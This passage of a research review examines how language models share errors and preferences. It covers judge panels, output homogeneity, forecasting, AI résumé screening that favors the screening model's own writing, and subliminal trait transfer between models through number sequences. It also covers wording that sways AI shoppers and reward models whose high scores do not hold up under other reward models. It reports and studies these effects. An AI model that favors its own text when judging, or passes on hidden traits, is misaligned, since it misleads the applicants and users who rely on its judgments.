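The MNLI results can also be used to estimate how much a second judge adds. The two pairs of siblings, one from OpenAI and one from Meta, had error correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for judges from different developers. By the formula, one judge and a sibling count as 1.39 votes, while one judge and an unrelated judge count as 1.44. However, in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different developers. Claude and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60, so together they counted as only 1.25 votes.

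Belonging to the same family mattered somewhat more on RewardBench, where correlations between judges from the same family were 0.109 higher than those between unrelated judges. But with only two same-family pairs, neither figure is a reliable estimate for model families in general. Choosing the best judge from each of the seven families did not make the votes independent either. On MNLI, that panel was worth 1.93 independent votes, fewer than the full panel, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

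A mixed panel can still reduce family favoritism, even if its judges make many of the same mistakes.

People were more independent by the same measure. On the three tests with human labels, ten labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. However, the correct answer on those tests is whatever most people chose, so when all nine models share a defensible reading that most people reject, it counts as nine mistakes. This can't explain the result on RewardBench, which has a fixed answer key and the highest correlation of the four tests.

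### Open-ended writing

Writing tasks have no wrong answers to compare, so researchers usually measure how similar the models' texts are. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per model to each request. They reported results for 25 of the models in detail. For 79% of model-request pairs, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from different developers, scored 0.81. For a typical request, the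 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models.

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers to the same request normally are. Random pairs of answers scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests. Jiang and colleagues describe that range as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison using pairs of answers from 43 of the original models. The answers in each pair responded to the same request with different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest averages between different models, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs scored above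 0.8 under a sampling method meant to increase variety, but both answers in each of those pairs came from the same model. The models do repeat themselves, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

Counting ideas directly is more informative. Jiang and colleagues saw two clusters of metaphors, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver. Schaeffer's team found that 90.2% of the 43 models' answers used the river and 3.3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models, 80.5% of answers used the river. People have also compared time to a river since ancient times, but neither study measured how often they do.

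*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) compares models' answers without embeddings by asking for single words. Parikh gave 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, 96 requests such as "Name a tree", and repeated each request eight times. Oak made up 95% of the answers for trees. Two of these answers picked at random would differ at most 10% of the time, so asking a second model would rarely produce a different tree. When told only to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

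People gave more varied answers. For 20 of the categories, Parikh compared the models with published records of the first example that came to people's minds. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' responses and 36% of the people's. Only 31% of people named oak. The comparison is imperfect because the people were American undergraduates from around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. But Wenger and Kenett (2025) also found in *We're Different, We're the Same* that different models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than different people's, even after controlling for the structure of the answers.

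Related models had a little more in common than unrelated ones. Parikh found that they gave the same uncommon answers more often than would be expected from how often each model gives uncommon answers. Of 93 models with at least one relative in the study, 56 most resembled a relative in their uncommon answers, compared with an expected 43. Switching to a model from a different family therefore increases independence slightly, but mostly in uncommon answers, since nearly all models share the common ones.

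Asking for something different may do more to vary the answers. In Schaeffer's experiments, rewording the request to demand originality reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified, but the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. Parikh found a similar pattern with an earlier panel of 44 models. Asking for "an unusual fruit" produced 12 different fruits instead of four, but durian and rambutan made up 78% of the answers.

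### Are newer models more alike?

In the Duke University study *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) looked for a trend over time. They gave 69 models released between March 2023 and July 2026 the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of ten everyday objects. One model returned no usable answers. The researchers sorted the models by release date into nine periods and, within each period, compared only models from different developers.

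The average distance between answers (1 minus their similarity) fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 on the Alternate Uses Task, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the open-ended requests. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different models representing each developer, and the distance fell every time.

The larger fall may reflect lists becoming more alike in length or layout rather than in ideas, because the researchers embedded each model's full list of uses as one text. Parikh had this problem in a pilot study, where one model stood out on an embedding measure mainly because of its wordiness and formatting. Using single-word answers, Parikh found that GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models had moved closer to the common answers over successive releases, while several of the newest Claude models had moved away. Across the six largest developers, Parikh found no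 significant trend after separating small models from large ones.

### Forecasts, and whether people absorb the errors

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, the forecast errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper concludes that the three models are worth about 1.3 independent forecasters, though the formula above gives 1.18. Each model also overestimated the chance that events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging their forecasts would not remove this shared bias.

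Because an error is the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0), which all forecasters share, even random guesses would have highly correlated errors. Suppose half the events happen, and two forecasters each pick a random number between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts one of about 0.083, so the correlation between the forecasters' errors is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.083} = 0.75$$

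That is almost as high as the three models' correlation. The paper contrasts the models with people, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A fair comparison would need individual people's forecasts on the same questions.

The study also tested whether the models' errors had passed to people. It used 179 questions on the forecasting website Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The website's combined human forecasts moved toward what the models later predicted, but they also moved toward the true outcomes, as forecasts should when new information arrives. Once the study accounted for this, the models' remaining influence was small and not statistically significant (coefficient 0.023, 95% interval −0.027 to 0.073).

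This doesn't rule out an influence, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to copy a model, since their average squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best of the three models.

Before ChatGPT's launch, the human forecasters already tended to overestimate the likelihood of events in the same subject areas as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may have learned these biases from human writing. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and the correlation was not quite statistically significant.

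### How much agreement is too much

All these findings depend on a judgment about how often independent models would agree. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) shows how much that judgment can matter. It reanalyzes data from the same two leaderboards as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which Garg also worked on.

Two models can seem to share mistakes simply because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model has a 90% chance of answering any of 50 easy questions correctly and a 50% chance on any of 50 hard ones, so both are 70% accurate overall. If they answer each question independently, they will both be wrong on an average of 13 questions (0.5 easy and 12.5 hard). A baseline that ignores difficulty predicts only 9. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.19, which comes entirely from the difference in difficulty.

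To allow for difficulty, Jo and colleagues used item response theory, a method for analyzing exams. It gives the probability that model $j$ answers item $i$ correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is model $j$'s ability, $d_i$ is how easy item $i$ is, and $a_i$ is how strongly success on that item depends on ability. The function $\Phi$ turns the result into a probability. The researchers estimated these values from the models' answers and then measured the agreement that the values did not explain. On both leaderboards, most of the apparent excess agreement shrank considerably, and some became slightly negative.

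This baseline may also hide the shared errors that an evaluator wants to find. The researchers treated every answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that attracted most of the models counted as difficult to avoid. If the models chose it because they had learned the same error from the same training text, the researchers would still attribute the agreement to difficulty.

The choice of models creates a similar problem. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models on Helm, the models seemed unrelated, because the method had learned which questions were hard for OpenAI's models in particular. Adding other developers' models revealed correlations among the OpenAI ones. The researchers saw the same pattern in small models they had trained to predict people's incomes. Very similar models can therefore look independent when the analysis includes no different models for comparison.

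A sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any agreement. For example, it could give every model a 100% chance of success on each question it answered correctly and a 0% chance on every other question. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing baselines for theoretical reasons and then checking whether the conclusion holds under several of them.

The right baseline depends on the purpose. An estimate of whether a panel will catch a mistake should count all shared errors, including those caused by difficult questions. In the example above, nine such models would count as about 3.6 votes even though they answer independently, and their majority would be right only half the time on the hard questions. Testing whether training or being related makes models alike requires separating those causes from difficulty.

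Kohli controlled for difficulty by grouping the items by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty measured this way explained only 6.8% of the panel's lost accuracy on MNLI with three groups and 13.5% with ten. But items that are easy for people can be hard for models, so the correction was probably incomplete.

Jo and colleagues could not determine whether the models on Helm were really independent or were too similar for the test to reveal their dependence. The evidence from Hugging Face, which covered 451 models from more varied sources, was clearer. When the researchers allowed for two kinds of ability instead of one, the models formed two clusters. These seemed to follow the models' families and contributors, and did not match differences in overall accuracy or in skill at particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some of the excess agreement among the Hugging Face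 models is real.

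## Hiring when the same model writes and screens the résumé

In hiring, favoritism and monoculture can affect the same people. If employers screen résumés with a language model that prefers its own writing, applicants who wrote their résumés with that model have an advantage at every employer that uses it. Surveys that Xu and colleagues cite suggest that by 2024, nearly 45% of job seekers had used AI on their résumés and 51% of companies used it in recruitment.

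Xu and colleagues found that models strongly preferred their own text to human text. They found much less evidence that a model prefers its own text to another model's, and only that preference would give applicants an advantage for using the employer's model rather than a different one.

### Machine summaries against human ones

Xu and colleagues started with 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used, taken from the résumé-building site LiveCareer.com. They removed the summary from each résumé and had each model write a new one of 30 to 80 words based on the remaining text. Seven of the models were plausible choices for applicants, and two were much smaller. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human-written one, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

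The study measures bias as how often the judge chose its own text minus how often it chose the human text. GPT-4o chose its own summary 98.8% of the time and the human one 1.2% of the time, a bias of 97.6 percentage points.

To control for quality, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that accounts for length, tone, grammar and how closely each summary matches the rest of the résumé. If $\beta$ is the remaining effect of the judge having written the summary, the adjusted bias is

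$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{1+e^{\beta}} - \frac{1}{1+e^{\beta}}$$

For GPT-4o, $\beta$ is 2.305, which corresponds to choosing its own text 91% of the time and the human text 9%, a bias of 82 points. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, in which the models only polished the human summary and were told not to add or remove any facts.

| Judge | Bias before controls | Bias after controls | Bias after controls, polished summaries |
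|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6 | 81.9 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.3 | 78.9 | 68.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.9 | 78.0 | 46.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.5 | 71.6 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 67.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.0 | 66.9 | 63.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.0 | 28.0 | 25.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 26.1 | 11.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −3.2 | −1.4 | −5.9 |

The study's headline range of 67% to 82% covers the first six judges. The controls are rough, because word counts and measures of tone don't measure how well a summary presents a candidate. Some of the human summaries were also weak. One sample describes the job the applicant wants but omits a degree and a second language, which most of the machine versions mention. The smaller bias for polished summaries suggests that such differences in content explain part of the original result. Even with polished summaries, the six judges had biases of 47 to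 69 points, some of which may be a fair response to better writing.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries even when human raters preferred the human-written ones. This is evidence of a real bias, but the raters saw only 30 pairs for each model.

Because each judge compared the human summaries only with its own, these results could also reflect a general taste for machine text.

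### Comparisons between models

Xu and colleagues also had three of the judges compare their own summaries with each other's. Before controls, DeepSeek-V3 favored its own summaries over Llama 3.3 70B's by 69 points and over GPT-4o's by 28 points. After controls, these gaps were 15.5 and 12.0 points. GPT-4o had no significant bias against Llama's summaries and favored DeepSeek's over its own by 17.9 points. Llama's bias against each of the other two models was within four points of zero.

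Even DeepSeek's result is weaker than it looks, because the table compares, before controls, how often the two judges in each pair chose the same model's summary.

| Summaries compared | Choices for the first model, when it was the judge | Choices for the first model, when its rival was the judge |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o | 64% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 53% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B | 73% | 49% |

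GPT-4o chose DeepSeek's summaries over its own more often than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek's 28-point gap therefore looks like a shared preference that the controls evidently didn't fully remove. With polished summaries, both judges chose DeepSeek's version over GPT-4o's about three quarters of the time.

The judges did disagree in the two pairs with Llama. DeepSeek and GPT-4o may have favored their own summaries, but Llama's choices were close to an even split in both pairs. A judge that could barely tell the summaries apart, or that chose mostly by the order they appeared in, would produce the same disagreement.

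The human ratings are inconclusive. Based on them, Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o was 13 points, with a 95% interval from −22 to 47, and the other two judges showed no significant bias.

The study also says nothing about family favoritism. It includes GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4-turbo but reports no comparisons between them.

### Newer models and complete applications

Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, tested newer models, including siblings. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates. Nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, sometimes seeing only the letter and sometimes also the candidate's CV.

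When the nine judges saw only the letters, they largely agreed on which models wrote the best ones. On average, Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked its own letters 2.1 places above the middle position and those of its sibling Gemini 3 Flash 1.9 places above it. But the judges as a group also gave these two models some of the highest scores, so much of the apparent family favoritism may be a taste the judges share.

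The CV made the choice of writing model matter much less, and the largest average bonus for any model's letters fell from 0.45 points to 0.12. DeepSeek V4 Flash showed the strongest self-preference, scoring its own letters 0.22 points above its average for the same candidates. The nine judges together gave those letters a bonus of 0.10, so about 0.12 of the 0.22 points could be self-preference. The same subtraction leaves 0.07 points for GPT-5-mini and 0.02 for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

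Small differences can still change who makes a shortlist. In the worst case, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that runs for free on a laptop, while the 25 weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Roughly two of the stronger candidates would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, and the difference in models caused about 1.8 more to lose theirs.

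### What the advantage is worth

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated 30 rounds of screening in each of 24 occupations, using GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B in turn as the judge. Each round had five candidates with two résumés each, one with a summary written by a human and one with a summary written by the judge. The judge picked four of the ten résumés, so a judge that favored neither kind would pick two of each on average.

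According to the study, applicants who used the same model as the judge were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting and smallest in agriculture and automotive work. If these are relative increases, a 10% chance of being shortlisted would rise to between 12.3% and 16%.

The real advantage in the simulation may have been larger. The study's chart labels the same results as the percentage for AI résumés minus the percentage for human ones. If these are shares of the shortlist, a gap of 60 points would mean AI résumés took 80% of the places and human ones 20%, a fourfold advantage. A gap of 23 points would mean 61.5% and 38.5%, a 1.6-fold advantage.

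The simulation compares AI users with people who wrote their own summaries. It doesn't show how a GPT-4o user would do against a DeepSeek user when GPT-4o is the judge. It also holds qualifications equal, so the judge has little besides the writing to compare.

### One screening model or several

Suppose two applicants each send one résumé to ten employers. The first wrote their own and has a 10% chance of being shortlisted by each employer, so they make one shortlist on average. The second used model A, which raises the chance to 16% wherever the screening model favors A's text. The table shows the average number of shortlists the second applicant makes.

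| What the screening models favor | All ten employers use A | Five use A and five use B | Ten different models, including A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their own text | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.06 |
| Any machine text | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If models favor only their own text, an applicant has an advantage only at employers that screen with the model that wrote the résumé. When ten employers use a mix of models, users of each of those models are favored at some of the employers. When all ten use model A, applicants who wrote with A are favored at every employer, and those who wrote with model B are favored at none.

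If models favor any machine-written text, using several screening models doesn't help people who write their own résumés, because they are at a disadvantage with every model. The evidence fits this case better, since the bias against human text was much larger and more consistent than any bias between models. Using several models would therefore mainly protect applicants whose AI tool differs from the screening model, and that protection would be limited if the screening models all favored the same tools.

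A shared model also concentrates shortlist places among fewer applicants. If the ten decisions were independent, an applicant with a 16% chance at each would have an 83% chance of making at least one shortlist, compared with 65% for an applicant with a 10% chance at each. If one model produced the same result every time, these chances would fall to 16% and 10%, because each applicant would make all ten shortlists or none.

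Real employers fall somewhere in between because jobs differ and companies adjust their systems. Both the pymetrics data from Bommasani and colleagues and the hiring simulations in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* showed some concentration of this kind.

### The argument for lock-in

Xu and colleagues warn that repeated rounds of hiring could create a "lock-in" effect, in which a dominant model's style becomes entrenched among applicants and adds to that model's advantage. They did not simulate repeated rounds. The argument depends on four premises:

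1. Applicants learn or guess which model will screen them.
2. They switch to that model because it improves their chances.
3. The model's style spreads as more people switch.
4. The spread of the style strengthens the model's advantage.

Applicants can easily learn that screening models can favor résumés they wrote themselves. *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, Smith Study Finds* (2026), a University of Maryland summary, lists coverage in the New York Post and Business Insider. Pilita Clark's Financial Times column *What if the HR department's AI prefers resumes written by AI?* (2026) describes the bias as a new danger in a hiring arms race. Finding out which model a particular employer uses is harder, though concentration among vendors makes it easier to guess. More than 60% of the Fortune 100 use algorithms from HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues. A rule requiring employers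 to disclose their screening model would help auditors, but applicants could also use the disclosure to choose which model writes their résumés.

Applicants have a reason to switch to the model the screener favors, even if everyone else does. Suppose an employer shortlists 10% of applicants, and users of the favored model are 1.6 times as likely to be shortlisted as other applicants. If half of the applicants use it, they have a 12.3% chance and the others have 7.7%. If everyone uses it, the chance is 10% again, but a single person who stopped would have only about 6.3%.

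Applicants can sometimes do better by switching to a model other than the one screening them. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. In the study by Pagan and colleagues, DeepSeek V3.2 ranked letters by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini highest when it also saw the CV. Well-informed applicants might therefore switch to the model whose writing most screening models favor. Cost may stop some of them, and the two free models that Pagan's team ran locally generally did worst.

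Some evidence suggests that AI rewriting makes applicants look more alike. *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment* (Pappalardo, 2026) used three open-weight models to repeatedly tailor real résumés to job postings, then ranked the résumés by their similarity to the posting. Competing résumés became more alike, and a single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five in a pool of 20.

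Much of this came from invented content, not style. Between 37% and 74% of the rewritten sentences made claims that the original résumé didn't support. Removing or replacing those claims undid nearly all the added similarity between applicants, though more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. The ranking used a similarity score, so the result may not hold for LLM judges.

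The weakest premise is that the advantage grows as more applicants use the favored model. Wider use doesn't strengthen a screening model's preference for its own style, and an advantage that every applicant has no longer helps anyone. The premise would be more plausible if developers retrained screening models on successful applications, but none of these studies tested that. A weaker form of lock-in doesn't require this feedback, because applicants may keep using the favored model only to avoid falling behind.

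Developers replace their models often, which could interrupt the process, and Pagan and colleagues expect their ranking of writing models to change as a result. Employers could also interrupt it by giving more weight to qualifications than to prose, and they may have to if AI makes written applications uninformative. Pagan and colleagues cite a study of Freelancer.com by Galdin and Silbert, who found that widespread AI use had this effect and led to high-ability workers being hired 19% less often.

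### Two remedies

Xu and colleagues tested two ways to reduce the bias against human summaries. One was an instruction to consider only the text's quality, not whether a person or an AI had written it. The other added two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, and took a majority vote.

| Judge | Original bias | With the instruction | With the majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
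| Llama 3.3 70B | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The instruction reduced the bias by 17% to 62%, and the vote reduced it by 60% to 71%. The instruction takes almost no extra work, but its effect depends heavily on the model. Neither result shows whether the remedy would reduce a model's preference for its own text over another model's.

The vote may have worked largely by adding noise. Suppose the large model chooses its own summary with probability $p$ and the two small models flip coins. The large model's summary then wins with probability

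$$\tfrac{3}{4}p + \tfrac{1}{4}(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2}p$$

This halves the gap between the two summaries, from $2p - 1$ to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. Coin flips would therefore reduce GPT-4o's bias from 82 points to 41, more than two thirds of the way to the 30 points that the vote achieved. The 1B model did choose almost at random between its own summaries and the human ones.

Random votes would weaken good judgments as much as biased ones, so a strong candidate would also lose half of their lead. The study reports how much the vote reduced the bias, but not whether the panel chose better candidates. An employer would need to know both before using such a panel.

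## Whether models built on one base share preferences that can be exploited

If many deployed systems share the preferences of one base model, a seller, job applicant or website owner could write a single text that appeals to all of them. This argument depends on four premises:

1. Models built on one base keep common preferences after different companies fine-tune them.
2. The way a text is written can trigger those preferences, whatever the text's merit.
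3. Text that sways one model sways its relatives more than it sways unrelated models.
4. Many deployed systems descend from a few bases.

There is good evidence that shared preferences survive fine-tuning and that wording can sway a model. There is much weaker evidence that the same text sways models built on the same base more than it sways unrelated models, and very little evidence on how many deployed systems share a base.

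The argument also does not distinguish shared tastes from shared weaknesses. Models share a taste if they tend to make the same choice among acceptable options, such as comparing time to a river. They share a weakness if the same influence causes them to make the same mistake, such as choosing a wrong answer because the question says most people chose it. A taste matters mainly when the options are close in quality, but a weakness can make a model choose a clearly worse one.

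### Preferences that survive fine-tuning

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, asked whether assistants' answers are so similar because of fine-tuning or because of their base models. They collected 50 answers to each of the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, using OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 models at several stages of training. After the first stage, fine-tuning on examples of instructions and responses, the average similarity was already above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only slightly. Answers to the same request tend to score high anyway, so the small later increase is more informative than the level.

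The researchers then fine-tuned the base model Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five subjects they planned to test. The model still had a favorite image for four of the five. In separate runs, they added one metaphor for each subject to the training data:

- When the added metaphor used the model's favorite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the new metaphors, depending on the subject.
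- When it used the sixth most common image, that image appeared in only 1% to 12%.
- When it used food, which the model had not used for these subjects, the model failed to learn it. After training on a comparison of time to a sandwich, it still compared time to a river 48% of the time.

Repetition could overcome this resistance. Five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor about time were enough for the model to adopt it. A base model's preferences are therefore more like defaults than fixed traits, and are most likely to persist on subjects that the fine-tuning data barely covers. These experiments used one small model and one kind of task, with far less data than companies use.

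Some preferences are also common to several base models. When the researchers prompted base models to act as assistants, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 all most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Their metaphors for time differed. Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of them, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76%. An outsider exploiting the shared preferences would not need the models to have the same base.

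Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared how much the base model and the fine-tuning data influence a model's cognitive biases. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two datasets, one originally used for OLMo and the other for T5. They repeated each combination with three random seeds. They tested the models for 32 biases, including the framing effect, in which a choice changes when the same fact is worded differently.

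The models' bias scores grouped more clearly by base than by fine-tuning data. On average, scores were 11% closer together for models with the same base than for models with different bases, but only 4% closer for models that shared fine-tuning data. The groups still overlapped considerably, and some individual biases changed a lot from one random seed to another. OLMo and T5 also have very different designs, which may exaggerate the effect of the base. However, the researchers found the same pattern in models that other developers had built on Llama 2 and Mistral, whose designs are much more alike.

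Reward models built on the same base also share preferences, and they can pass these on to other models because their scores guide reinforcement learning. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models, all built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Gemma-based models favored words about relationships, such as "love", while the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom. Among the ten highest-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged five relationship words and no achievement words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.67 relationship words and 2.33 achievement words.

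To separate the effect of the base model from that of the training data, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical preference data and settings. The gap between them narrowed early in training and then stabilized. Reducing it substantially took about 100,000 preference pairs, and even that many did not close the gap between reward models built on Qwen and those built on Llama or Gemma. Two models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that team's training method may preserve more of the base model.

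These were single-word answers, so they don't show how much the difference affects scores for whole texts. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested longer answers and found that reward models had a slight but statistically significant preference for text from their own base model or its family, even after accounting for their training data.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Models with a common base can also acquire new preferences from each other. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, subliminal learning, in 2025. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tune a student on those sequences and then ask it about animals. The student sometimes shares the teacher's love of cats, although the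 training data never mentioned cats.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers have found subliminal learning in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. It appears most consistently when the teacher and student are built from the same model. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a theorem about training, and a simplified version of the theorem shows why the shared starting point matters.

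Let $\theta$ be the weights that both models start with, and $\theta + \delta$ the teacher's weights after it acquires the trait. On the training prompts, the change $\delta$ shifts the teacher's outputs by about $J\delta$, where $J$ records how strongly each output depends on each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to $J^{\top}J\delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

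$$\delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\delta = \lVert J\delta \rVert^2 \geq 0$$

so the step cannot point away from the teacher's change, even if every prompt is about numbers. A student with different starting weights has no such guarantee, because the gap between its outputs and the teacher's no longer comes from $\delta$ alone.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites Schrodi and colleagues, who found that trait transfer depends on the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of training removed most of the effect.

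A common base makes transfer much stronger but isn't necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave small Pythia and OLMo research models a preference for an animal and had them write number sequences to train student models. They counted how many students became more likely to name the animal than any student in a control group. The last column gives the median increase in that probability among only the students that passed this test, so it overstates the typical effect.

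| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 points |
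| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Even in the last row, 774 students passed the test, far more than the 229 that would rarely be exceeded by chance. Part of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When the researchers replaced the numbers in each sequence with numbers drawn at random according to the teacher's frequencies, Pythia students still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, but OLMo students showed only 5% to 36%.

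*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes subliminal learning to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. Tang and colleagues disagree because they also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that student models can pick up related traits as well as the teacher's own, so checking only for the original trait could miss some transfer.

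Subliminal learning shows that a preference could spread among models built on the same base when one trains on another's output, even after a developer removes every mention of the preference. It doesn't show that separately fine-tuned models keep a common preference. Preference leakage, by contrast, seems to work largely through visible writing habits, so it readily spreads between models with different bases.

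### Wording apart from merit

Many models respond to wording and presentation even when the options are equally good. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) measured this effect in money in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They had models recommend one of two closely matched products, one of which had an extra sentence of the kind sellers use. They then raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. They tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta, using headphones and coffee machines as the products.

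In six of the test conditions, the model chose the product with the extra sentence at least 95% of the time when prices were equal, so the sentences looked equally effective. Measured in money, however, their effects ranged from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price, or $1.60 to $21.40 extra on a $100 product.

Some of these choices may be reasonable, since a claim that thousands of customers bought a product is evidence of quality if it is true. The clearest test of wording is a change that leaves the information the same, because a buyer that pays substantially more after such a change has a weakness and not just a preference. Stating how many buyers keep a product instead of how many return it had one of the largest price effects in the study.

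*Judging the Judges* (2026) found a similar problem with formatting. Two human annotators preferred formatted answers to plain ones with identical content 57% of the time on average. On the same 30 pairs, four of the five judge models preferred the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it 53% of the time.

Sellers can't count on a model's rewrite of a product description to increase sales to AI buyers. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite one product's description in each of eight categories without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4 as the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. But 75% of the combinations of category and buyer showed no significant change. The averages come mostly from a few large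 gains, including one of 23.6 points for a phone cover.

These studies establish that wording can sway models, but not that the preferences come from a shared base. Many of the same influences work on models from several developers. In *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), claims about popularity lowered the accuracy of every shopping model by 18.5% to 24.5%. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models and found cognitive biases in all of them.

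### Relatives compared with strangers

A model's score for a text can combine the text's merit with tastes that it shares with other models:

$$S_i = q + w + u_{b(i)} + e_i$$

Here $q$ is the text's merit, $w$ is its appeal to a taste all models share, $u_{b(i)}$ is its appeal to a taste shared by models built on base $b(i)$, and $e_i$ is its appeal to a taste peculiar to model $i$. The argument about common bases requires $u$ to vary substantially from text to text.

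Suppose a model's score for a text is the sum of four independent, normally distributed parts. True merit accounts for 50% of the variation in scores, taste shared by all models for 20%, taste shared only by related models for 20%, and factors specific to the individual model for 10%. If one model scores a text 2 points above average, the expected score is 1.8 points above average from a related model and 1.4 from an unrelated one, while the text's expected true merit is only 1 point above average. In this example, related models overrate the text more, but unrelated models also overrate it because of the taste that all models share.

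Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came closest to measuring whether models built on one base share exploitable preferences. They trained the language model T5 from scratch five times with different random seeds and built five reward models on each base. They then used one reward model to select the highest-scoring of several answers and scored that answer with the others. Reward models that shared the first one's base overrated the answer, while those built on other bases scored it significantly lower, and this gap remained with larger models.

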